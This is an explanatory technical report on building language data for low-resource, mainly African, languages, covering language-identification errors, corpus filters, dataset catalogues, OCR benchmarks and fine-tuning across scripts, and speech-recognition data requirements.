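Most language identifiers compare the letter sequences in a text with those typical of each language. This easily separates Hausa from Finnish, but neighbouring languages share much of their vocabulary and spelling, and a short line may contain nothing that tells them apart. Kwon and colleagues counted 4,323 errors involving Kinyarwanda, most often with Kirundi, a closely related language spoken in Burundi. The same pairs were confused in at least four of six test sets, so the errors come more from the similarity of the languages than from any one collection of text.

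A language identifier can also assign only the languages on its list. If Chichewa is missing, the identifier labels a Chichewa page as another language, often a related one. Smaller languages are more likely to be missing, so their text tends to end up in the corpus of a larger related language.

The identifiers' training data makes this worse. Kwon and colleagues found that religious text, mostly Bible translations, made up 73% of the African-language sentences in GlotLID's training data and 95% of AfroLID's. A forum post full of English words and abbreviations looks little like scripture in the same language. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence that GlotLID favours religious text when it sorts web pages, so the resulting corpus is skewed towards religious text too.

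Sometimes no single language label is right. Volunteers gave two different labels to 2,043 lines in CommonLID, and for 1,218 of those lines both labels were kinds of Arabic. Where native speakers disagree, a program's "error" may partly reflect where someone drew the line between two dialects.

Kwon and colleagues added a second program that specialises in groups of easily confused languages, and the average score on 30 such languages rose by 1.57 points. The gain was small partly because many of the scores on their own test were already above 94.

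### What wrong labels do to a corpus

A page labelled with the wrong language is lost from its own language's corpus and added to another's. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) gives two examples. In one, the language-identification program GlotLID labelled an Uzbek page of birthday text messages as Hausa. In the other, an English reference to an article about Nigerian states was labelled as Dagbani, a language of Ghana.

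Such mistakes do the most damage to rare languages, even when the identifier is rarely wrong. Let π be a language's share of all pages, *r* the share of its pages that the identifier finds, and *f* the share of other pages that wrongly get its label. The share of the resulting corpus that is really in the language is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose one page in 20,000 is in the language, roughly the share of Faroese in Common Crawl, and the identifier finds 90% of them. Suppose it also wrongly assigns 0.02% of all other pages to the language (*f*), which is GlotLID's average per African language in the CommonLID study. Out of a billion pages, the identifier correctly finds 45,000 and wrongly adds about 200,000, so about 18% of the resulting corpus is in the right language. The error rate on live web pages could be lower than in a test, because most pages are in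 easily recognised English, or higher, because many consist of lists, menus and names.

AfroLID's scores show the same pattern. When Adebara, Elmadany and colleagues introduced it in 2022, it scored 96 on their own test. In the CommonLID study it scored 44 on the languages it covers, but Kwon and colleagues measured 91 using only CommonLID's African lines. The gap between 44 and 91 is probably due to the non-African text, because AfroLID has only African labels and so must give one to every Indonesian or Spanish line.

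According to Artemova and colleagues, a 2022 audit by Julia Kreutzer and colleagues found that most sentences in web-derived corpora for many languages were not in the right language. Language identifiers have improved since then, so the audit does not describe today's corpora, but the CommonLID results suggest that the problem persists for rare languages. Mislabelled corpora make a language look better covered than it is, which Kwon and colleagues call a form of representation washing.

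The Pretoria lab guards against this by requiring two identifiers, AfroLID and GlotLID, to agree on a page's language. In the example above, if their mistakes were independent, they would jointly mislabel only about 40 pages in a billion and still find some 40,000 genuine ones. But both were trained largely on Bibles, so they will share some mistakes. The rule kept only 109,062 (12%) of the 892,000 pages shortlisted from the enlarged crawl. Some of the rejected pages were surely not in African languages, and others were probably genuine pages whose language one identifier did not know or confused with a related one. The lab gives no count of either.

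### Filters for quality, length and repetition

Web pages include spam, navigation menus and machine-generated junk, so corpus builders filter them before training. Some filters also remove text in languages they were not meant to affect. While cleaning CommonLID, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used a quick program to remove stray English lines, but found that it also deleted too much Shona, Southern Sotho and Nigerian Pidgin, so they exempted those languages by hand. A developer who runs the same filter over hundreds of languages may never notice such losses, and Chichewa, a Bantu language like Shona, could easily be affected too.

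Other filters use a model to score how useful a page is, and the score can depend on style as much as on content. Common Crawl (2026) describes work on FineWeb-Edu, a widely used filter of this kind, in which reformatting a document to look like a Wikipedia article reversed the filter's decision about 7% of the time. Such a filter could reject a Hausa farming guide because it is written as a conversation.

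Native speakers and OpenAI's GPT-4o both rated the Arabic seed sites, and they mostly agreed on the best and the worst. Among the sites in between, GPT-4o rejected 29% of those that people had rated medium quality, but only 23% of those they had rated low quality. Arabic is far better supported than Chichewa, so a model's judgement of Chichewa pages is unlikely to be more reliable.

Length filters are cruder but remove more text. The Pretoria lab combined its own pages with existing collections, then discarded roughly 9 million of the resulting 26.6 million or so documents, about a third, because they were too short. The rule is reasonable, since very short texts add little to a model's training and their language is hard to identify, but it removes the largest share of text from languages that people write mostly in comments, greetings and messages.

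The lab lost about 1 million more documents when it removed duplicates. Software typically computes a short code from each text and keeps only one of any texts whose codes match. This stops a model from memorising text that many sites repeat, and the loss is mostly harmless. But if a Hausa news story appears twice, labelled once as Hausa and once as Arabic, a program that ignores labels may keep the copy labelled Arabic. Exact matching can also miss duplicates, because several of the pooled collections draw on Common Crawl and the same page may appear in two of them with slightly different clean-up.

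### Checking the licence

Some developers accept only pages that carry an explicit licence to reuse them, which most web pages lack. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a collection, built mainly for Dutch, in which software checks each page's code for links or tags that name a Creative Commons licence, a standard permission notice. Some of these licences are still too restrictive. Wikipedia is one of the few clean sources for many small languages, but its licence requires anyone who adapts the text to share the result on the same terms, which conflicts with the Dutch project's rules on commercial use.

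The collection's first release processed seven crawls but kept only eight languages, and Afrikaans was the only African one. A Hausa page would therefore have been excluded even if its licence was clear. Keeping so few languages is a fair choice for a Dutch project, but developers who reuse the collection get only those eight languages from it.

Researchers can also lose permission to use a source later. JW300, a large collection of parallel text, was once a standard resource, but researchers are no longer allowed to use it. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues report that owners increasingly withdraw permission, especially for good and popular sources. The Pretoria lab records each source's licence, so it can at least remove a withdrawn source without rebuilding everything.

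### What remained in the African corpus

After these steps the lab had 16.5 million documents, with 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. Its sources included Wikipedia and FineWeb-2, a large multilingual collection of web text. The 109,062 pages from the seeded crawl make up less than 1% of the documents. The whole corpus has about 0.6% as many tokens as Dolma, an English corpus of three trillion tokens. This percentage overstates the corpus's relative size, because models often split words in African languages into more tokens than English words.

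Five languages hold two-thirds of the tokens in the corpus, and Afrikaans and Swahili alone hold about half. Another 173 languages have under a million tokens each and together make up 0.1% of the corpus. Of these, 86 have fewer than ten thousand tokens each, about as much as a long magazine article. The lab's later training experiments try to reduce this imbalance by changing how often each language appears in training.

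The lab argues that much of Africa's "missing" text exists but has been mislabelled. Its examples and the CommonLID scores make this plausible for languages with an active web presence, such as Hausa. But the lab does not report how many pages better labels recovered, and even a thorough search finds very little text compared with an English corpus. For the 86 languages at the bottom, better language identifiers could increase the amount of text several times over and still leave too little to train on.

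### Datasets that the catalogues miss

Datasets that researchers have already built can be hard to find too. Tan and Duan (2026), in *Beyond Catalogue Counts*, looked up the 200 most widely spoken languages in two major catalogues. The LRE Map is a register that researchers fill in themselves, often when they submit conference papers, and the Linguistic Data Consortium distributes datasets under managed, often paid, licences. For each language they computed a Resource Density Index:

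$$\text{RDI} = \frac{\text{number of datasets}}{\text{speakers in millions}}$$

The index, averaged over the two catalogues, was zero for 118 of the 200 languages, meaning that neither catalogue listed any datasets for them. Another 23 languages had less than one dataset per ten million speakers.

Tan and Duan then searched the research literature for datasets in these 141 languages. For each language, they took up to 400 papers and used a language model to pick out citations that seemed to refer to a dataset, which produced 812 candidates. Annotators removed 145 that were not datasets or could not be confirmed, and merged or removed 58 duplicates. That left 609 datasets in 53 languages.

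| Language | Speakers (millions) | Datasets in the two catalogues | Datasets found in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 252.4 | 34 | 196 |
| Marathi | 99.3 | 14 | 41 |
| Hausa | 94.4 | 14 | 16 |
| Setswana | 13.7 | 0 | 26 |
| Chichewa | 14.5 | 0 | 1 |

The result weakens the claim of scarcity more for some languages than for others. Setswana appeared to have no datasets in the catalogues, yet researchers have produced more for it than for Hausa, which has about seven times as many speakers. The search changed little for Hausa and raised the number of Chichewa datasets from zero to one. Indonesian accounts for almost a third of all the datasets found. The search found nothing for 88 of the 141 languages.

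The true numbers are probably higher. Tan and Duan searched mainly English-language papers, and their method missed languages that a paper covered but did not name. They also left Hugging Face out of the catalogue count, so a developer might still find data there where the count is zero.

Some datasets described in papers are not openly available. Only 356 of the 609 had a working link to an open download or unrestricted access. The rest had dead links, no link or restricted access. Most are also text collections made for particular tasks, such as sentiment analysis or translation, and cannot replace the large amounts of raw text that pretraining needs. They are more useful for fine-tuning or testing an existing model. Before paying for new recordings or labels in Setswana, a funder should ask the researchers behind the 26 existing datasets what they still have and on what terms they would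 share it.

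## Reading printed and handwritten pages: OCR

Much of the writing in low-resource languages exists only on paper. Meng, Bateman and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Mobilizing the Archive*, extract parallel text for translation from a collection of scanned grammars, dictionaries and language overviews that covers more than 4,000 languages. Mining the web for parallel text works reliably for only about 200. A scan is an image, so nobody can search it or train a language model on it until OCR software has converted it to text. OCR is almost perfect for clean printed English, but its output is useless in some other scripts.

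### How OCR software reads a page

Older OCR programs work in stages. After finding the lines of text, the earliest ones cut each line into characters and compared each one with stored character shapes. This works for printed English, where the letters stand apart, but works badly for scripts whose letters join. *Finetuning Vision-Language Models as OCR Systems for Low-Resource Languages* (Chung and Choi, 2025) describes early programs for Manchu, the language of China's last imperial dynasty. One broke handwriting into strokes, matched these to a library of known strokes and reassembled the letters, but it made mistakes whenever the writing was distorted.

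Later programs skip the cutting. A neural network moves along the line and, for each narrow strip of the image, assigns a probability to every character it knows and to a "blank". The software then merges repeated characters and drops the blanks, so the sequence *c, c, blank, a, t, t* becomes "cat". The network relies mostly on the shapes, so it needs little knowledge of the language. However, it needs training images of text lines in the right script, and it depends on the earlier stages. If the line finder clips the top of a line, the accents are lost before recognition starts.

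A vision-language model does the whole job in one pass. An encoder divides the image into small squares and converts each into a list of numbers, and a language model then writes out the text token by token. LightOnOCR-2, for example, joins an image encoder to a version of Qwen3, Alibaba's general language model. The probability of a transcription *y* of an image *I* is a product over its tokens:

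$$P(y \mid I) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, I)$$

Each token therefore depends on both the image and the text written so far. If a smudge hides the last two letters of "drinking water", the model can almost certainly work them out from the earlier text. In a language that was rare in pretraining, the earlier text helps much less, and it may pull the output towards the spelling of a language the model knows better. In a script without its own tokens, such as Adlam, the model also has to write each letter byte by byte.

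### A test of 158 scripts

*GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 of these systems in April on 158 of the 172 scripts in Unicode. The researchers took real sentences, mostly 30 to 100 characters long, from sources such as Wiktionary and a large language-identification dataset, and rendered them as images in freely available fonts. For each sentence they made a clean image and a degraded one that imitated an old document, with textured paper, faded ink and distortion. The 16,375 sentences included 4,000 in Latin script and up to 100 for most other scripts. The researchers prompted each system to transcribe the text without commentary.

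The main score is the share of sentences with a character error rate (CER) of 5% or less. This allows one error in a 30-character sentence and five in a 100-character sentence. The team sorted the scripts by how much of the web uses them. Latin was the only script in the top group, followed by nine mid-resource scripts (Arabic, Chinese, Cyrillic, Devanagari, Greek, Hebrew, Japanese, Korean and Thai), and the other 148 were low-resource. The table gives the percentage of clean sentences that met the 5% limit, with every script in a group counting equally.

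| System | Latin | Nine mid-resource scripts | 148 other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 95.3 | 82.7 | 7.7 |
| dots.ocr | 91.8 | 78.3 | 7.7 |
| HunyuanOCR | 85.3 | 73.9 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 83.2 | 66.7 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 76.2 | 39.7 | 0.3 |
| Average of all 14 | 87.6 | 60.0 | 2.3 |

Even a sentence that passes may need proofreading. If errors fall independently, the chance that a word of *n* letters contains at least one is

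$$1 - (1 - \text{CER})^n$$

If errors are independent, a character error rate (CER) of 5% gives a six-letter word a 1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.265 chance of containing an error, so about one word in four is wrong. With a CER of 1%, it is about one in 17. Real errors often cluster because a stain tends to spoil several letters of the same word, which lowers the share of damaged words. A researcher searching an archive by keyword can probably tolerate one wrong word in four, but a nurse reading a dosage can't.

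The 7.7% average is typical of almost none of the 148 scripts. In 130 of them, Gemini got no sentence nearly right. The whole score comes from the other 18, and in 12 of those it got at least 63% of sentences nearly right, including 99% in Tamil, 98% in Gujarati and 97% in Armenian. Kargaran and colleagues conclude that there is a threshold, and that a system has either had enough training in a script or it hasn't. Most of the scores fit this, but a few scripts still in use fall in between.

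### Results for scripts in daily use

The following table gives the same score for some of the scripts that people use today.

| Script | Languages | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | dots.ocr | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Bengali, Assamese | 63 | 73 | 27 |
| Sinhala | Sinhala | 74 | 89 | 1 |
| Ethiopic | Amharic, Tigrinya | 19 | 65 | 0 |
| Myanmar | Burmese, Shan | 32 | 13 | 0 |
| Khmer | Khmer | 28 | 6 | 0 |
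| Thaana | Dhivehi (Maldives) | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| N'Ko | Manding languages of West Africa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adlam | Fulani | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hanifi Rohingya | Rohingya | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini is the best system overall, but it would be a poor choice for Amharic, where dots.ocr, which anyone can download, gets more than three times as many sentences nearly right. For Khmer, Gemini does better than dots.ocr. An agency therefore has to compare systems on its own script. None of the 14 systems got even a third of the sentences nearly right for Burmese or Khmer. For the last three scripts in the table, all 14 scored zero and none produced any output in the correct script, although the Rohingya sample had only 28 sentences.

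GPT-4.1 scored zero on Ethiopic and Khmer for a different reason. It wrote in the correct script every time but got too many letters wrong. Someone who cannot read Amharic might reasonably assume that the page of Ethiopic characters matched the original.

### Text in the wrong script

OCR systems rarely return a blank output when they can't read a page. Kargaran and colleagues checked the script of each output and found that, on average, only 12.5% of outputs were in the correct script. Another 68.4% were in a different script, 13.1% were junk such as endless digits or punctuation, and 6.0% were blank. Some of the substitutions were between related scripts, such as Coptic and Greek. Others seem to reflect only how common a script is in training data, and most of the wrong-script output was in Latin, Arabic or Devanagari. N'Ko came out mainly as Arabic.

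These averages also give every script equal weight, so extinct scripts raise them above the rate for a typical living script. Results also vary widely between systems. dots.ocr left 42.1% of outputs blank and produced 38.3% in the wrong script, while Gemini left 0.5% blank and produced 70.2% in the wrong script. For an office digitising records, a blank is much better, because staff can see that they need to type the page themselves. Text in the wrong script is at least easy to catch, because a simple program can compare its characters with the expected script. That check would miss GPT-4.1's wrong Amharic, which is in the expected script.

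The team tested whether GPT-4.1 would read better if given the language, the script and a sorted list of the exact characters in the image, which is more than a user would normally know. Across 149 scripts, the share of sentences it read nearly correctly rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Results improved for 21 scripts, declined for three and did not change for 125. The share rose by more than 20 points for Chinese characters, probably because the list ruled out thousands of alternatives. The team concludes that the main obstacle is a lack of training in the script itself. GPT-4.1 was well behind the leading systems on rare scripts, so hints might help those systems more.

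The team also found that accuracy broadly rises with the amount of web text in each script, which supports the idea that OCR now depends on pretraining. But this is only a correlation. Scripts with little web text also tend to have few transcribed page images, so a system could fail on Khmer because it had too little of either.

### Limits of the test

Rendered sentences are easier to read than real pages. They have no columns, tables, stamps or handwritten notes, and the 148 low-resource scripts had a median of one font each, against 1,907 font families for Latin. All six systems that the team compared on degraded images scored lower on them. On Latin text, the relative loss was 14% for GPT-4.1 and 20% for olmOCR-2, another of the 14 systems. The rendering also put traditional Mongolian, a vertical script, into horizontal lines, which may explain some of the failures on that script.

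Tests on rendered text can greatly understate how many errors an OCR system makes on real pages. Dilhara and Jayatilleke (2026) report in *Cross-Temporal Sinhala OCR* that Surya, a free OCR system, had a word error rate of 2.6% on rendered Sinhala in an earlier study. On real pages of Sri Lankan legislation, its rate was 26.6%.

Giving each script equal weight makes the overall results look worse than they are for most readers, since Linear B, which Greeks stopped using over 3,000 years ago, counts as much as Bengali. In October, Meng and colleagues ran a similar test on sentences rendered in more than 200 languages and 31 scripts, but averaged over languages instead of scripts. The CER was 7.9% for dots.ocr, which had averaged 82.6% on Kargaran and colleagues' low-resource scripts, 11.4% for HunyuanOCR and 34.1% for PaddleOCR-VL. Sometimes dots.ocr repeated the same text endlessly. When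 Meng and colleagues detected this and reran the page with more randomness in choosing tokens, its CER fell to 5.7%.

The 14 systems date from early 2026 or before. The only two closed commercial models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model built for cheap bulk use, so the results don't show what the strongest commercial models can do today. Kargaran and colleagues maintain an online leaderboard where newer systems can be added.

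### Languages that share a script

The Latin score of 95.3% is an average over many languages, and some score much lower. Kargaran and colleagues give the example of Icelandic *þ*, which systems often confuse with *p*. Many African languages also use extra Latin letters and marks. Hausa has the hooked letters *ɓ*, *ɗ* and *ƙ*, and Yorùbá has dots under vowels and tone marks above them. In Yorùbá, *ọkọ̀* means "vehicle" and *ọkọ* means "husband". If OCR drops the marks, both become *oko*, which means "farm", so a spell-checker would not catch the mistake.

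The benchmark's scoring may hide some of these errors. It scores four versions of each output, including one with all combining marks removed, and counts the best. Kargaran and colleagues do not specify whether the software also removes the marks from the correct text. If it does, an output with missing tone marks could still get a perfect score. Meng and colleagues, who needed accurate text for translation, report that OCR has trouble with marks and with letters that look identical but have different computer codes, such as Latin and Cyrillic *a*. In Gitxsan, a language of western Canada, their OCR model failed to recognise the line under letters such as *ḵ*.

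Arabic script varies even more. Languages such as Persian and Urdu have added their own letters, many letters differ only in their dots, and writers often leave out vowel marks. In *GlotOCR Bench*, most systems recognised the script almost every time, but the best score was only 63%. In *MORE* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual documents, HunyuanOCR scored 97.5 on Latin text and 80.2 on Arabic, while dots.ocr scored 97.8 and 76.2. A system that reads newspaper Arabic well may therefore still do badly on a Kurdish or Hausa document in Arabic script.

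### Lakota: 35 pages of training data

If a system can't read a language, fine-tuning it on a few transcribed pages often helps. Wright, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR*, tried this for Lakota, an endangered language of the northern United States with about 2,000 speakers. Over more than a century, linguists and speakers have produced more than ten spelling systems for Lakota. It is written in Latin letters with many added marks, so it gives some idea of what to expect for languages like Yorùbá.

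The team scanned 1,137 historical pages and transcribed 44 of them by hand for the experiments. Of these, 14 came from printed learning materials. The Lakota linguist Ella Deloria typed the other 30 in the 1930s, with the marks added by hand. Just over half of the text was in Lakota and the rest in English. The team divided the pages into ten groups, trained on eight (about 35 pages), used one to monitor training and tested on the last. They then rotated the groups until they had tested on every page.

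Without training, the best free system, GLM-OCR, had a character error rate (CER) of 17.1%. Most of the errors were missing marks, and the basic letter was right more than 97% of the time. The word error rate was 50.3%, lower than the 68% expected for six-letter words if character errors were independent. This difference would be expected if the errors were concentrated in the Lakota words and the English words were mostly correct.

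Wright and colleagues tried two ways of fine-tuning. One trained the model to transcribe the image directly, and reached a CER of 4.4%. The other gave the model the image together with a first-draft transcription to correct, and reached 3.9%. Correcting the draft without the image gave a CER of 10.6% at best. For Lakota alone, fine-tuning cut the CER from 32.6% to between 6.2% and 6.7%, which is still higher than the overall 4.4% and 3.9%.

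With the second method, a single transcribed page helped, four pages brought the CER below 10%, and nine did almost as well as 35. So few pages were probably enough because the model could already recognise the letters and only had to learn the marks.

The 3.9% also depended on people drawing a box around every line of text, which is slow work. When a program found the lines instead, the CER rose to about 7%, partly because it clipped marks off the tops of letters and missed handwritten notes. On whole pages without line boxes, the CER was about 12%. The team had trained the models only on hand-drawn boxes, so training on automatic ones might recover some of the lost accuracy. But for someone planning to digitise an archive, 7% is a more realistic expectation than 3.9%.

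The models are small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so the pages never have to go to a commercial service. This matters to the Lakota partners, who want the wider archive open only to members of the tribe. Wright and colleagues will not publish the transcribed pages for the same reason. They did not measure how much proofreading time the lower error rate would save.

### Sinhala: old laws and poor scans

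Dilhara and Jayatilleke had a larger dataset for Sinhala, the main official language of Sri Lanka, which has its own script. They corrected the text of 1,010 pages of legislation from 1981–1989 and 2000–2019, and used 707 for training and 202 for testing. Before this training, LightOnOCR-2 had a CER of 88%, meaning it got almost nothing right. The first version of DeepSeek-OCR officially supports Sinhala but still had a CER of 61%.

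The researchers fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a block of weights *W*, LoRA learns two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, and uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. In the best Sinhala run, the shorter side of each matrix was 32. At that size, *A* and *B* together have only about 65,000 weights for a 1,024 by 1,024 block, which has about a million. The run needed just one consumer graphics card.

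| System | CER, all test pages | CER, 1981–1989 | CER, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightOnOCR-2, fine-tuned | 1.05% | 1.66% | 0.58% |
| Google Document AI (commercial) | 2.06% | 3.26% | 1.18% |
| Surya (free) | 8.84% | 12.80% | 5.15% |
| Tesseract v5 (free) | 10.69% | 18.07% | 4.05% |

On the faded scans from the 1980s, Tesseract, a long-established free engine that reads line by line, got about 70% of the words wrong. On the newest pages it beat Surya, so an engine chosen by testing on clean modern documents could be the wrong one for an archive. Image size also mattered. With the longest side of the page reduced to 700 pixels, LightOnOCR-2 still had a 25% error rate after fine-tuning. It reached 1.05% only with 1,540 pixels and some other changes to the settings. Small marks presumably disappear when the image shrinks.

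The 1.05% is probably a little optimistic for other kinds of documents. The team split the data randomly by page, so pages from the same law may have been in both the training and the test set, and laws repeat many phrases. Annotators produced the correct text by fixing Document AI's output. Any mistakes they missed would make both Document AI and a model trained on the same text look more accurate than they are. The team also left out forms and tables, which are much of what a government office or clinic would want to digitise.

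Still, the result shows that a system that fails completely on a script can learn to read it from a few hundred labelled pages, so at least part of what *GlotOCR Bench* measured as a lack of pretraining can be fixed this way.

### Training on synthetic images

Developers who lack transcribed pages can train models on synthetic images, as Chung and Choi did for Manchu. They fine-tuned three vision-language models on 60,000 images of single words. The best, based on Meta's Llama 3.2, correctly transcribed 98.3% of a separate set of synthetic words and 93.1% of 218 handwritten words from an 18th-century court manuscript. An older kind of network, which recognises shapes in sequence without a language model, correctly transcribed 99.8% of the synthetic words but only 72.5% of the handwritten ones.

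This suggests that vision-language models transfer better from clean images to real writing, perhaps because they have seen so many other kinds of images in pretraining. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the test was small. Chung and Choi also saved many versions of each model during training and chose the one that did best on the same 218 words, which inflates the scores. The test did not include finding words on the page, because a program had already cut the manuscript into single words.

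*From Zero to OCR* (2026) describes a free system for printed Kashmiri, which has its own form of Arabic script. Its developers built it from a text corpus and four fonts, without any annotated images. Chung and Choi cite a project by Miguel Escobar Varela on Jawi, an Arabic-based script for Malay, in which training on only 911 transcribed samples brought a vision-language model to a character error rate of 8.7%, though about one word in four was still wrong.

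### Training several scripts together

Languages can also share training data across scripts. *What Can Low Resource Languages Learn From Each Other?* (Achyuth P, Shah and Arora, 2026) reports that training on several scripts at once helps. The study covered ten Indian scripts, with fewer than 10,000 real images and about 240,000 synthetic ones per language. In *GlotOCR Bench*, however, learning Devanagari often did not help a system read neighbouring scripts.

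They first trained a separate model for each language, starting from the same English one, and compared the models layer by layer. The early layers, which detect edges and strokes, had turned out very similar, and only the later ones differed much. Training ten separate models therefore means learning the same strokes ten times. To avoid this, the team took the difference between each language's weights and the English weights,

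$$\tau_\ell = \theta_\ell - \theta_{\text{English}}$$

where θ stands for all the weights of a model and ℓ for a language. They added these differences together to make a single model, and then trained it further on all the languages at once.

On printed words, the separate models were right 96.1% of the time on average and the merged model 97.4%, which is about a third fewer errors. Most of the gain came from training on all the languages together, which gave 97.3% without the merging step. All the test images were single words that someone had already cropped, so a full page would be harder.

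The same approach helps with handwriting. *UniLipi* (2026) describes a system for 13 scripts in historical Indian manuscripts, with an average CER of 6.9%. The scripts include Newar (5.1%), Sharada (5.2%) and Grantha (12.4%), in which no system in *GlotOCR Bench* got a single sentence nearly right. The tests were different, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a system trained on these scripts can clearly read them. Pretraining on more scripts also slightly lowered the error rate when the developers later fine-tuned the system on a new script. For modern handwritten pages in Indian scripts, *IndicPage OCR* reports that fine-tuning closed over 90% of the gap in CER between free and commercial systems, and about 80% of the gap in WER.

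### Questions about forms and receipts

Many users don't need a transcription and would rather ask a model for the name or total on a form. The answers are harder to check, because there is no transcription to compare with the page. Thuon and Theang (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand Low-Resource Khmer Documents?*, tested this kind of question answering with 370 questions on 62 Cambodian invoices, receipts and quotations. These documents mix Khmer with English and amounts in riel with dollars, so the model has to find the right field as well as read it.

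Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of the three open models compared, answered 51.9% of the questions correctly. Its correct answers were English words, numbers and dates. It got all 50 questions with answers in Khmer script wrong, a failure that is not visible in the overall score. On questions about names, many of which are in Khmer, it was right 11.4% of the time.

The team then asked the model to transcribe the document before answering, but this made no real difference (51.1%), probably because the model repeated the same reading errors. Adding text from Tesseract raised the overall score to 61.9%, but only eight of the 50 Khmer-script answers (16%) were right. With PaddleOCR, another free system, the overall score was almost the same and the Khmer-script score was still zero. The score for names rose to 37.1% with Tesseract, which is still far too low for registering or paying people.

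The test covers only three models from one family, and the largest has eight billion weights, so stronger commercial models may do better. Thuon and Theang show the output of three such commercial models, including ChatGPT 5.5, for one set of Khmer delivery details, and characters are missing or wrong there too. One example can't establish an error rate, but it suggests that an agency that wants to process its own paper forms should test a model on names and addresses in the local script, and score those separately from the numbers and English.

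## Speech recognition and the cost of recorded data

OCR can only recover written text. Where people write little, recorded speech is the main source of data, and voice services may be the only ones most speakers can use. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) sorts languages by literacy. Swahili, Hausa and Yorùbá have many readers and an adult literature. Bambara, a major language of Mali, has a fairly stable spelling and some books, but few people read it fluently because Malian schools teach in French. Most African languages with a writing system have almost no readers.

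A voice service would let a Bambara speaker who can't read ask a question by phone and hear the answer. But most voice tools first transcribe speech into text, so developers still need people who can write Bambara to prepare the training data.

### Fine-tuning a recogniser

To build a speech recogniser for a new language, developers usually fine-tune an existing speech model. OpenAI trained Whisper on transcribed recordings, only about five hours of which were in Swahili. W2v-BERT, another common choice, was trained on 4.5 million hours of untranscribed speech in 143 languages, learning to predict stretches of sound that had been hidden from it.

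After this pretraining, W2v-BERT converts sound into useful lists of numbers but does not produce text. Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, therefore added a final layer that scores the letters of the new language for each slice of sound, much as line-reading OCR does for strips of an image. They cut the recordings into clips of 2 to 30 seconds and trained until performance on a separate set of recordings stopped improving. Whisper already produces text, so they continued its training on the new language.

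### How many hours it takes

CLEAR Global brought together results from several teams that had fine-tuned recognisers on growing amounts of speech. The table adds figures from *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025), in which Akera, Nafula and colleagues trained the Whisper models for Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda.

| Language | Model | Word error rate (WER) by hours of transcribed speech |
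|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | Whisper large v3 | 47.6% (1 hour), 12.5% (50), 10.9% (100), 9.82% (200), 8.2% (500), 7.1% (1,400) |
| Kinyarwanda | W2v-BERT | 10.9% (250), 9.6% (500) |
| Swahili | W2v-BERT | 9.7% (200), 8.8% (400) |
| Zulu | W2v-BERT | 16.3% (250) |
| Kikuyu | W2v-BERT | 25.2% (140) |
| Fulani | MMS | 40% (120) |
| Fulani | W2v-BERT | 57% (120) |

Meta pretrained its speech model, MMS, largely on religious readings. In Kinyarwanda, W2v-BERT needed 500 hours of recordings to get its error rate below 10%, while Whisper needed 200 hours from the same collection. The choice of model can therefore save hundreds of hours of recording.

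Akera and colleagues consider a WER below 13% good enough for practical work, such as drafts that a person then corrects. Even at 10%, if errors were independent, only 35% of ten-word sentences (0.9¹⁰) would be entirely correct, and at 25% only 6% would be. A hotline might still sort calls by topic with that many errors, but it could not rely on the transcripts for instructions or payments. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which describes recognisers for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, recommends human checks and a way to pass difficult cases to staff wherever mistakes could do serious harm.

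### Bad transcripts and different kinds of speech

The Kikuyu and Fulani results are poor even though both languages had over 100 hours of speech. CLEAR Global's partners inspected the Kikuyu data and found that some recordings had no text and some transcripts contained unexplained tags, besides the inconsistently stored letters mentioned earlier. The Fulani data was noisy. For both languages, adding more hours of speech improved results only slowly or erratically.

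Akera and colleagues had a similar experience with Whisper and about 270 hours of Kikuyu. The average WER was 30.3% across 6,910 test clips. They used simple rules to look for causes of error in the 2,187 clips with a WER of at least 40%. For 38.6% of these clips, the reference transcript, against which the output is scored, was unreliable. That share is uncertain, because the rules also counted very short transcripts with high error rates as unreliable, and another 48.2% of the clips had no identified cause. But faulty transcripts make a recogniser look less accurate than it is when they are used for testing, and reduce its accuracy when they are used for training.

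The kind of speech recorded also matters. CLEAR Global attributes the Zulu result of 16.3% partly to the language's complex sound system. But Nahabwe and colleagues reached 7.9% with the same kind of model and only 50 hours of Zulu read aloud, so the recordings are a more likely explanation than the language. In the same study, all four models scored below 4% after training on 50 hours of read Afrikaans. After 100 hours of conversational speech, they scored 28–31% for Akan, spoken in Ghana, and 36–42% for Bemba, spoken in Zambia.

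### The price of halving errors twice

From all these results, CLEAR Global estimated that each doubling of the training data cuts WER by 19.2%. If a recogniser has an error rate of WER₀ after *h*₀ hours, the rule predicts that after *h* hours it will have

$$\text{WER}(h) = \text{WER}_0 \times 0.808^{\log_2(h/h_0)}$$

The exponent is the number of doublings. CLEAR Global stresses that the rule is only illustrative, since it rests on few languages and models.

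Suppose a recogniser has a word error rate of 40% after training on 50 hours of recordings, and an agency wants 10%. If each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 0.808, cutting it to a quarter takes log(0.25) / log(0.808), or about 6.5 doublings. That is about 90 times as much data, so the agency would need roughly 4,500 hours.

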